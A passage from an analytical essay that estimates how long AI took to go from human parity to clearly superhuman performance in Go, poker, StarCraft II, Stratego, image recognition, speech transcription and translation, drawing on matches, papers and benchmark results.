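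Master's rating is about 1,200 points above the best human's, which corresponds to roughly one human win in a thousand games. Most of these ratings come from games between programs, which may exaggerate the gap, as in chess. But Master also won all 60 of its online games against human professionals. If the professionals had had a 10% chance of winning each game, the probability of losing all 60 would have been about one in 560. Most of these games were fast, which favours a machine, though Ke Jie did no better in slow games.

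The gap from March 2016 to January 2017 is about ten months. It is 14 months if the endpoint is the Ke Jie match, and 19 if it is AlphaGo Zero. An earlier starting point would lengthen the gap much more.

| Start of the clock | Time to January 2017 |
|---|---|
| 2009, low amateur dan level | 7 to 8 years |
| January 2012, strong amateur level (5 dan) | 5 years |
| October 2015, first win over a professional | 15 months |
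| March 2016, win over Lee Sedol | 10 months |

Grace's figure of more than 30 years, from before 1987 to 2017, starts from beginner level, so nearly all of it is time AI spent crossing the range of human skill. The starting date is uncertain because it relies on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and from a Go wiki. Fotland warns that early programs rarely played in human tournaments.

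Other teams soon built programs that could beat top professionals. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. The leading open-source program is now KataGo, which trains through self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did.

### An attack that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas ordinary programs model the opponent as a copy of themselves. The researchers could query the network but could not see its parameters. They trained the program first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

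The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game under the computer rules while the attacker was ahead. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the protected version of KataGo and got a more serious attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often one move before. Against the unprotected program, the attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough for it to be much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions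 per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This would be nearly impossible if a single rating could capture a player's strength. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against several leading programs.

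### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested newer versions of this defence and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table gives the results of fresh attacks. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 positions per move.

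| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, with positions from newer attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defended program's training computation. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself has an opponent with the same blind spot and gets little practice at exploiting it. The defences made attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched deeply, but none removed a mistake that novices can easily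 learn to avoid.

The attack remains a standard example of how strong game-playing systems can fail. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it alongside a method that finds such failures with less compute, by searching for situations that an agent handles badly, without training a special opponent.

Taken literally, Pelrine's results break the rule that the best human should score under 10%. They do not show that people play better Go than KataGo, and the 2017 date still holds against opponents who try to win by playing well. But superiority in deployment also requires a program to keep its lead against opponents who look for weaknesses, and KataGo did not. People had used KataGo for about three years before anyone published the weakness, and finding it took a lot of computation, so a long winning record was poor evidence that no such flaw existed. Nobody outside DeepMind can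 check whether Master had the same flaw, because the company never released the program.

### How many stones professionals need

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, receiving a two-stone handicap. Shin lost the first game badly but then won the second by 4½ points and the third by 11½. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, the two stones are worth about 17 points. Shin tried to protect that lead by simplifying the position early and avoiding fights.

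The time limits also helped Shin, who had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, people in the Go world had thought even one win for Shin would be a success, because KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who received two stones. Readers of a headline such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* could easily mistake the result for a win on equal terms.

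Three games are too few to measure the handicap precisely, since a player with a 30% chance in each game would win such a series about one time in five. Still, two stones seem to be roughly enough to give the best human an even contest in a slow game, and most professionals probably need at least three. Two stones are a large advantage at this level. Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99% at the start of the third game, so a player who needs two stones for an even contest would have very little chance without them.

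## Poker, StarCraft II and Stratego

In poker, StarCraft II and Stratego, unlike in chess and Go, players hide information from each other, and AI's progress has been less even. In two-player no-limit poker, programs went from a narrow loss against top professionals to a clear win in 20 months. In StarCraft II, DeepMind stopped near the level of the best players, so it is not known how long reaching clearly superhuman play would have taken. DeepMind's Stratego program also came close to the best players, in 2022. Three years later, a university team's program beat the game's most successful player at a tiny fraction of the cost.

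### How programs learn to bluff

A chess program can search for the best move in a position, but in poker the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. Opponents soon learn to call someone who always bluffs and to fold against someone who never does. Brown and Sandholm also point out, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, that the right play in one situation can depend on what the player would have done in situations that never came up, so a program cannot analyse each position separately.

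The standard solution is counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play that teaches a program how often to take each action.

1. The program starts by choosing its actions at random and plays a hand against itself.
2. For one of the two players, it works out what every possible action would have earned at each decision, including the actions that player did not take.
3. It compares each action with the average result of its current strategy. Suppose it calls half the time and folds half the time, and calling would win $30 while folding would lose $10. The average is $10, so calling gets a "regret" of +$20 and folding gets −$20.
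4. It adds these numbers to running totals, and in later hands it chooses the actions with higher totals more often.
5. It does the same for the other player, and repeats the process over a huge number of hands.

In a two-player game, the program's average strategy over all these hands approaches a Nash equilibrium. A player who follows such a strategy and takes both seats equally often cannot lose in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

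### Limit poker

In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The limit version fixes the size of each bet, which keeps the game fairly small, at about 10^13 distinct decisions. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates the first better-than-average program, the University of Alberta's Loki, to 1997.

In July 2007 the University of Alberta's Polaris, which used counterfactual regret minimisation, played the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver. To reduce the effect of luck, the university dealt the same cards in two parallel matches, so that Polaris held the cards in one match that a human held in the other. According to the university's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the humans won two sessions, Polaris won one, and one was a draw. The humans finished $395 ahead over 3,990 hands, about ten cents a hand in a game with $10 and $20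 bets. The difference was not statistically significant.

Harris (2008) reported in *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* that a stronger version of Polaris won a rematch against a team of professionals in Las Vegas a year later. WordDisk's *Polaris (poker bot)* gives the score as three sessions won, two lost and one tied, a record that two equal sides would often produce. Ho reported in *U of A computer wins poker competition* that Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta team, nevertheless had "no question" that Polaris now played as well as the best humans. Together, the two matches are reasonable evidence that AI reached top-human level in limit poker in 2007 or 2008, about ten years after it passed the average player.

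In January 2015 the Alberta group announced Cepheus, whose strategy was so close to perfect that no opponent could expect to win a meaningful amount against it. The gap between human parity and clearly superhuman play in limit poker was therefore seven or eight years at most. It could have been shorter, but we lack the usual evidence for an earlier date, a series of matches against top professionals. We also can't infer from a near-perfect strategy how badly the best humans would lose to it. As in draughts, they might lose only narrowly to a perfect player.

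### No-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which raises the number of decisions in the two-player game to about 10^161, too many for any computer to go through even once. The table compares the main two-player matches in both versions of poker. Margins are in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

| Match | Hands | Winning margin per hand | Strength of the evidence |
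|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, limit, July 2007 | 3,990 | Humans by 10 | Not significant |
| Polaris, limit, July 2008 | 6,000 | Polaris by 33 | Three sessions to two, with one tie |
| Claudico, no-limit, spring 2015 | 80,000 | Humans by 92 | Just short of significance |
| Libratus, no-limit, January 2017 | 120,000 | Libratus by 147 | P = 0.0002 |

Claudico, from Carnegie Mellon University, played four of the world's best two-player specialists. Spice and Watts (2015), in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, put the humans' combined lead at $732,713 in chips. According to The Robot Report, individual results ranged from a win of $529,033 for Bjorn Li to a loss of $80,482 for Jason Les. Claudico's developers called the match a statistical tie, which is correct by the usual convention. But if Claudico's results varied from hand to hand as much as its successor's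 did, two equal sides would finish that far apart only about 6% or 7% of the time, so the humans were probably still a little better.

Claudico's successor, Libratus, finished its match on 30 January 2017 with a lead of $1,766,250, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. It beat each of its four opponents, including Dong Kim and Les, who had both played Claudico.

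Libratus first used counterfactual regret minimisation to solve a simplified game with fewer bet sizes and similar hands grouped together. During play, when a hand reached the third of its four betting rounds, or sometimes earlier, Libratus calculated a new, much more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand. It chose this strategy so that the opponent would gain little or nothing from the change, whatever cards they held. Brown and Sandholm measured how much this helped by playing Libratus against their best program from 2016. Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, within the margin of error, when it used only the strategy for the simplified game, and won by 63 thousandths when it also calculated new strategies during play.

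The professionals had 20 days to look for weaknesses in Libratus, but their search also helped it fix them. Each night, it computed better responses to some of the opening bet sizes they had used most.

Luck makes the 10% threshold for clearly superhuman play hard to apply to poker. Based on Libratus's margin and P value, a professional would still be ahead after 100 hands about 46% of the time, and that chance would fall below 10% only after roughly 15,000 hands. The match was eight times that long. Libratus was therefore clearly superhuman over any length of play that tests skill. Claudico was close to the professionals but probably behind them in May 2015, so the gap between parity and clearly superhuman play in two-player no-limit poker was under 20 months.

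In 2019 Pluribus, a program built by Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, "decisively" beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. Playing a Nash equilibrium doesn't protect a player from losing to several opponents, so Pluribus looked a few moves ahead and considered different ways its opponents might respond. Without an earlier, closer match against players of that standard to mark when AI reached parity, we can say that AI had passed them by 2019 but not how long that took.

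### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. They act at the same time, and each sees only the areas near their own units. Korzekwa estimates that AI took about 21 years, from 1998 to 2018, to go from beginner to high professional level in the StarCraft series.

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached that level by first imitating human games and then playing against other versions of itself. Ordinary self-play works badly in StarCraft because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that plays only its latest copy may cycle through them without improving. DeepMind therefore trained its main programs against a league of current and past versions, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.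 The league included "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the others, much as researchers later trained an attacker against the Go program KataGo.

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in private matches. StarCraft II has three playable races, and Dario "TLO" Wünsch was not playing his usual one. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz was, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes him as one of the ten best players of that race. In January 2019 MaNa won a live game against a new version that had trained for only seven days. It had to move a camera around the map, as people do, while earlier versions could see everything visible at once. MaNa won by exploiting its obvious failure to manage its units.

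MaNa had also faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game in December, so he could not find a weakness in one game and use it in the next. The 5–0 score is therefore weak evidence of how AlphaStar would have done in a long match.

### The dispute over speed

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged 277, against MaNa's 390, and concluded that it had won through better decisions. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the recordings and found the averages misleading. Many of a professional's fastest actions are repeated key presses that hardly affect the game. AlphaStar played fastest in battles, where its orders were precise and useful. Six times, it averaged more than 500 actions per minute for over five seconds of combat, while Korzekwa could not confirm that any human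 had exceeded 400 to 450.

A former grandmaster-level player, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, called the whole debate misguided because deciding quickly is part of being good at StarCraft. That is a fair reason to accept AlphaStar's results, since Deep Blue also won by calculating faster than any human. But Deep Blue used its speed only to choose moves, which an operator then made on the board, while AlphaStar could also carry out its decisions faster and more accurately than human hands can. Korzekwa's evidence makes the December matches a poor test of whether AlphaStar was the better strategist.

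DeepMind accepted tighter limits for its next test: AlphaStar had to use the game's camera, could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and reacted with a delay. A professional player approved the conditions. From July 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously against people on the game's European server and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Vinyals and colleagues placed it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players.

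Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* puts AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of players but says it could not beat the very best. That ranking leaves room for about 135 better players on one continent's server. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was "not yet even close" to world-champion level and still had trouble with unfamiliar strategies. The anonymous games also did not test how AlphaStar would do against a strong player who could study it and play it repeatedly.

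DeepMind ended the project at that point. AlphaStar may have been at top-human level under the looser rules of December 2018, but it was somewhat below that level under the limits of 2019. No later match appears to have settled whether AI can clearly beat the best StarCraft II professionals on similar terms.

AlphaStar showed few signs that its improvement was levelling off. It ranked in the top 16% of players after imitating human games, in the top 0.5% after 27 days of league training, and in the top 0.15% after 44 days. With another month of training, it might have surpassed every human player, or its progress might have slowed near the top, where opponents are much stronger.

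Recent work on related games is only indirect evidence. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a smaller real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Those players still won 26% and 36% of their games, so the program did not meet the 10% standard.

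General-purpose AI models have not produced a clearly superhuman StarCraft player either. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. The best model's programs won 7% of their games against the strongest programs written by people. This test is very different from training an AI on the game itself for weeks.

### Stratego

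In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players learn what an opponent's piece is only when it fights. The opponent can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with the 1,326 pairs of cards a poker opponent can hold. The methods that let poker programs recalculate during play require far too much computation with that much hidden information.

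DeepMind's DeepNash therefore used no search during play. It learned entirely through self-play, with a training method designed to settle on an equilibrium instead of circling around it. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash reached the top three of both the 2022 and all-time rankings on the Gravon games website.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that DeepNash was still below the best humans. They had built a rival program, but the DeepNash paper itself claims only "human expert level". A website ranking also depends on who plays there, and is weaker evidence than a long match against a champion.

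In 2025, the Stratego program Ataraxos played a 20-game match against Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. The match lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer could rest and plan between games, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt. He received a $1,000 fee, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. At the world championship that August, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

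Niemeijer's score of 15% is slightly above the 10% line, though 20 games are too few to tell the two figures apart. Good Stratego players also have to take risks and vary their play at random, so weaker players win more often than they do in chess. Matches between top players are usually very close, and nobody at that level had won by such a margin before. I therefore count Ataraxos as clearly superhuman, with somewhat less confidence than for Libratus.

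Ataraxos also learned through self-play. To keep it from cycling through the same strategies, Sokota and colleagues made large changes to its strategy early in training while pulling it strongly towards random play, then gradually reduced both. They also trained a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos used this network to generate plausible arrangements of those pieces, played out its possible moves in each, and shifted its strategy towards the moves that did best. This took just over a second per move.

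Ataraxos's main training run took one week on 16 processors, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. The main run's computing cost was about a five-hundredth of DeepNash's, and it used a thirtieth as many practice games. Better methods explain the improvement over DeepNash, since DeepMind had already spent far more on computation than Ataraxos needed.

In Stratego, AI took about three years to go from human parity to clearly superhuman play if DeepNash was at top-human level in 2022. Otherwise, it could have taken much less time, because Ataraxos might have passed the best human and pulled clearly ahead within its one week of training. Nobody tested it against champions during that week.

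### When a project ends early

The 2025 Stratego result shows that AI had not stalled at the game, though it could easily have seemed so in 2024. By then a leading company had spent heavily on Stratego, fallen short of a clear win and moved on.

StarCraft II may be in the same position now, and its parity gap is best recorded as unknown. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster seven years ago, but those years don't count as a parity gap because a gap measures progress only while somebody is trying to close it. Continued work might not have closed the gap quickly either, since StarCraft could still prove harder than Stratego at the very top. Leaving such games out of the record would bias it toward games where developers cared enough to continue.

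## Image recognition, speech and translation

Between 2015 and 2018, Microsoft announced that its programs had matched or passed people at labelling photographs, transcribing telephone calls and translating news from Chinese into English. It based each claim on a comparison between a program's score on one benchmark and a score for people. Other researchers repeated the comparisons with better human baselines or new test material and found that people were still ahead. AI reached parity later, after ten months for one set of telephone calls, about five years for photographs and five to seven years for translation. No one has shown that AI has a clear lead over the best people at any of the three tasks.

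| Task | Announcement | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | February 2015 | 4.94% errors | 5.1% errors |
| Transcribing calls between strangers | October 2016 | 5.8% errors | 5.9% errors |
| Translating Chinese news into English | March 2018 | No significant difference from people in raters' scores | |

### Labelling photographs

The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, used top-5 error to score programs that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. For each photograph, a program names five categories, and it makes an error only if none of them matches the label. The rule allows five guesses because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even if it shows several things. A program that recognises a keyboard, a mug and a lamp on a desk cannot determine from the photograph which of them the label names.

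The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, reported 4.94% in February 2015 and claimed this was the first result to surpass human-level performance.

The human figure of 5.1% comes from the contest organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Untrained people cannot feasibly choose among all 1,000 categories, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out, so the organisers' two annotators first learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred photographs. The better annotator labelled 1,500 photographs, and on a set that size the difference between 5.1% and Microsoft's 4.94% is about two photographs.

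The other annotator labelled 258 photographs and got 12.0% wrong, while GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, got 5.8% of the same photographs wrong. If this annotator had set the standard, AI would have passed trained humans by 2014.

The standard for untrained people is just as uncertain. AI Impacts asked five people, including its own researchers, to try the task with no time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, and AlexNet beat their median of 19% in 2012. By this measure, AI took three years to go from untrained to trained human level. But the best of the five made slightly fewer errors than the second trained annotator, although on different photographs. AI Impacts also lists five years of progress beyond trained human level, but that period ends in 2020 because the group published its page then. It does not measure how long AI took to go from parity to clearly superhuman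 performance.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a much more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five trained people spent months working out every valid label for 40,000 photographs. About half came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set built by repeating ImageNet's procedure. The five then took the test, choosing from all 1,000 categories.

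Only the latest programs, from 2020, matched the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of objects, which exclude animals and plants, people were still about four percentage points more accurate than the best program on ImageNet and ten points more accurate on ImageNetV2. Every program did worse on ImageNetV2, the newer set, and *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) calls this drop unexplained. The new photographs were probably not harder in general, since people did equally well on both sets.

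AI therefore matched a well-trained person on ImageNet about five years after parity was announced, but in 2020 it still had not done so on new photographs of the same kind.

### How label errors hide a lead

If programs moved far ahead of people after 2020, ImageNet could hardly have shown it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that when people reassessed the labels of the 50,000 validation photographs, 3,163 (6.3%) had to be discarded because no proposed label survived. That share is larger than the whole error rate Microsoft announced in 2015. On such photographs, a program can raise its score by learning the original labellers' usual mistakes, but not by answering correctly.

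In the half of the data that Shankar and colleagues took from ImageNet, about 20% of photographs have more than one valid label, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). The paper also examines the remaining mistakes of top programs, which by then scored over 97% on these corrected labels. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were valid answers, while about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

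The corrected scoring is also lenient. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) explains that the scoring leaves out problematic photographs and accepts answers that reviewers marked as unclear. Because programs score above 97%, a perfect one would score less than three points higher. ImageNet can still reveal obvious mistakes, but it can no longer distinguish an excellent program from a superhuman one.

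Researchers have since moved to harder visual tasks, where people often still lead. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* described a test in which staff photographed the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI models which step of the instructions first used each part. The top models got around 40% right. Epoch AI had no firm human score, but its informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. Matching parts to a diagram takes more than recognising objects, so the result does not show that AI is worse than people at labelling photographs, but it does mean that parity on ImageNet did not extend to all visual tasks.

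### Transcribing conversations

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate. They compare a transcript with a reference transcript and count the words that are wrong, missing or added:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the program writes "the cat sat on a mat now", it has made one substitution and one insertion in six words, so its error rate is 33%. All errors count equally, whether the program misses an "um" or a "not".

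In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft compared their program with a professional transcription service on two standard sets of recorded telephone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The program made slightly fewer errors than the service on both sets.

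IBM then measured human performance again. Saon, Kurata and colleagues had several expert transcribers transcribe the recordings and reported the best result in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017).

| Transcriber | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's program, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
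| IBM's best human transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's program, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On CallHome, the two human figures differ by 4.5 percentage points, fifteen times Microsoft's lead over its own transcribers. The transcription service Microsoft used was a fair measure of ordinary professional work, so Microsoft's program had probably reached the level of a competent human, but it had not reached that of the best transcribers.

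In August 2017 Microsoft announced an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best human transcriber. Microsoft had therefore met the stricter standard for parity on those calls ten months after its first announcement. The new claim did not cover CallHome, where the gap was much larger.

The remaining errors were mostly of the same kinds for people and programs. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) reports one notable exception: Microsoft's program tended to confuse "uh" with "uh-huh". People rarely do, probably because speakers usually say "uh" when they want to continue and "uh-huh" when they want the other person to go on.

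Telephone benchmarks also avoid some of the hardest conditions in ordinary speech. For instance, they record each caller on a separate channel, so a program never has to separate two voices. Accent and dialect are another problem. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested five companies' systems on interviews with Americans and found average error rates of 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers (*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, 2020). They did not test human transcribers on the same interviews, but both figures are several times the error rates behind the parity claims.

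Later programs trained on much more varied recordings. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI compared its Whisper model with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings. The most accurate service, which used computer-assisted transcribers, had an error rate about one percentage point lower than Whisper's. The purely human services had error rates only a fraction of a point lower than Whisper's.

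Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested British listeners and several programs on speech with background noise and speech through face masks. The largest Whisper model beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise. Pub noise was the condition closest to several people talking at once, and few studies directly compare programs with human transcribers on that kind of speech. The listeners were ordinary native speakers, not professional transcribers, so the study shows a lead only over average people.

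Recent translation contests have shown that automatic transcripts still contain errors. WMT, an annual conference that runs the field's main comparison of translation systems, used YouTube clips in 2025 and gave entrants transcripts made by Whisper. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that these clips were the hardest material to translate, probably because of transcription errors. For the Czech clips, people corrected the transcripts before the human translators began. In the 2026 instructions, WMT's organisers again warned entrants that the automatic transcripts would contain errors. Whisper dates from 2022, and newer systems may do better, but its errors on ordinary videos show that the Switchboard result was a poor guide to accuracy on everyday speech.

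### The 2018 translation claim

Translation has no single correct answer, so Microsoft needed people to judge the results. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for human and machine translations. Microsoft asked bilingual crowd workers to score translations of individual sentences from a standard set of news stories, and its best systems met the definition.

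This definition makes parity easier to claim when the test is weak. If raters overlook subtle errors, or see too little text to notice them, two translations of different quality can get similar scores. Within months, two research groups re-evaluated Microsoft's published translations and found three such weaknesses in the original test.

- **Isolated sentences.** Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare human and machine versions, first one sentence at a time and then as whole documents. With single sentences, the raters had no significant preference on how well the translation conveyed the meaning. With whole documents, they preferred the human version. A machine that translates each sentence separately may give the same person or product two different names, which a rater can notice only by reading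 on.
- **Inexpert raters.** Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that professional translators agreed with each other more often than non-experts did, and were better at telling human translations from machine ones.
- **Translated source text.** About half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the structure of the original language, so it is easier to translate back. When Toral and colleagues used only sentences first written in Chinese, human translations were better.

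Microsoft's result was still a real advance, because a few years earlier readers would rarely have mistaken a machine's Chinese-to-English translation for a person's, even one sentence at a time. But the re-evaluations showed that people were better at translating whole news stories.

### Where machines now rank above human translators

WMT has since adopted the critics' corrections in its own tests. In 2025 it used whole documents originally written in the source language, and professional translators rated most of the results. The organisers also chose texts for their difficulty. For 15 of the 16 language pairs, professional agencies supplied a human translation, called the reference, which raters scored in the same way as the machine translations.

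The table gives the results for the 13 pairs where raters scored translations from 0 to 100.

| Translation | Human reference | Best system | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 12.9 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 7.9 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 6.3 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 5.5 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 4.2 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 3.0 |
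| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 2.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2.3 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |

For the other two pairs, raters counted and weighted errors instead. Human translators did better than the systems from Japanese to Chinese and statistically tied with the best ones from English to Korean. At least one system ranked above the human reference in nine pairs, and the reference ranked above every system in five. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in most pairs. The Maasai result means little, since raters gave even the human translation less than 10 out of 100 and often disagreed.

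The size of a language explains only part of the pattern. People did better than machines in Icelandic and Estonian, which have relatively few speakers and little text to learn from, but they also did better in Japanese, while machines did better in Bhojpuri. The human translations also varied in quality, because each language pair had its own sponsor and several agencies took part. The human reference translation for Russian, where machines had their largest lead, scored lowest in an automatic quality check.

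Human reference translations have been falling behind machine translations over several years, though unevenly. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the results of earlier WMT tests in which specialists marked every error. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. From English to German, the reference came first in 2023, but the two references in 2024 came sixth and ninth out of 19 entries. From Japanese to Chinese, the reference came second in 2024 and first in 2025, when the test used new texts and a new translation.

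Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, put human references in the winning group for seven of 11 language pairs. In 2025, human references were in the winning group for six of 15. The languages and texts changed between the two years, so the fall is only rough evidence of progress in machine translation.

In Microsoft's original direction, Chinese to English, the human reference translation ranked 12th of 16 in 2023. This suggests that parity held up five years after the announcement, but the reference was easy to beat because raters found errors in 87% of its segments. The evidence is better for English to Chinese, where ten systems outscored the human translation in 2025 under the stricter conditions. The delay from the 2018 parity claim was therefore five to seven years, depending on how much weight one gives the 2023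 result.

### Are the machines better than good translators?

The WMT reference translations are a weak standard for top human performance. Kocmi and colleagues note that the references do not necessarily get the editing that a publisher or a court would require. In SlatorPod's *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie*, Kocmi, who leads the WMT comparison, adds that the translators worked under time pressure, got tired and were not allowed to start from a machine's draft. A system that beats the references has outperformed competent professionals under ordinary working conditions, but it may still be worse than an excellent translator with enough time.

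English-to-Ukrainian raters spent an average of only 23 seconds on each segment, which was typically a paragraph or more. One person did all the rating for Czech to German and for English to Czech.

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, repeated part of the 2024 English-to-Russian comparison with 13 professional linguists and no time limit. The linguists spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translated segment, compared with 34 seconds for the original raters, and found about seven times as many errors. They scored accuracy and fluency separately, and the human translation averaged 83.9 across the two, almost exactly the same as the best system, from the company Dubformer. On a count of errors weighted by severity, Dubformer came first and the human translation came third of eight.

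In 2018, better raters turned an apparent tie between human and machine translation into a human win. In the study by Popov and colleagues, better raters moved the human translation from third to first on the overall score, with a lead of less than a tenth of a point. The researchers conclude that the best systems may have passed people in accuracy while still writing less fluently. The study covers one language pair, and its systems date from 2024, so newer ones may have closed the fluency gap. It is good evidence that machines have matched a professional translator, but not that they are clearly better.

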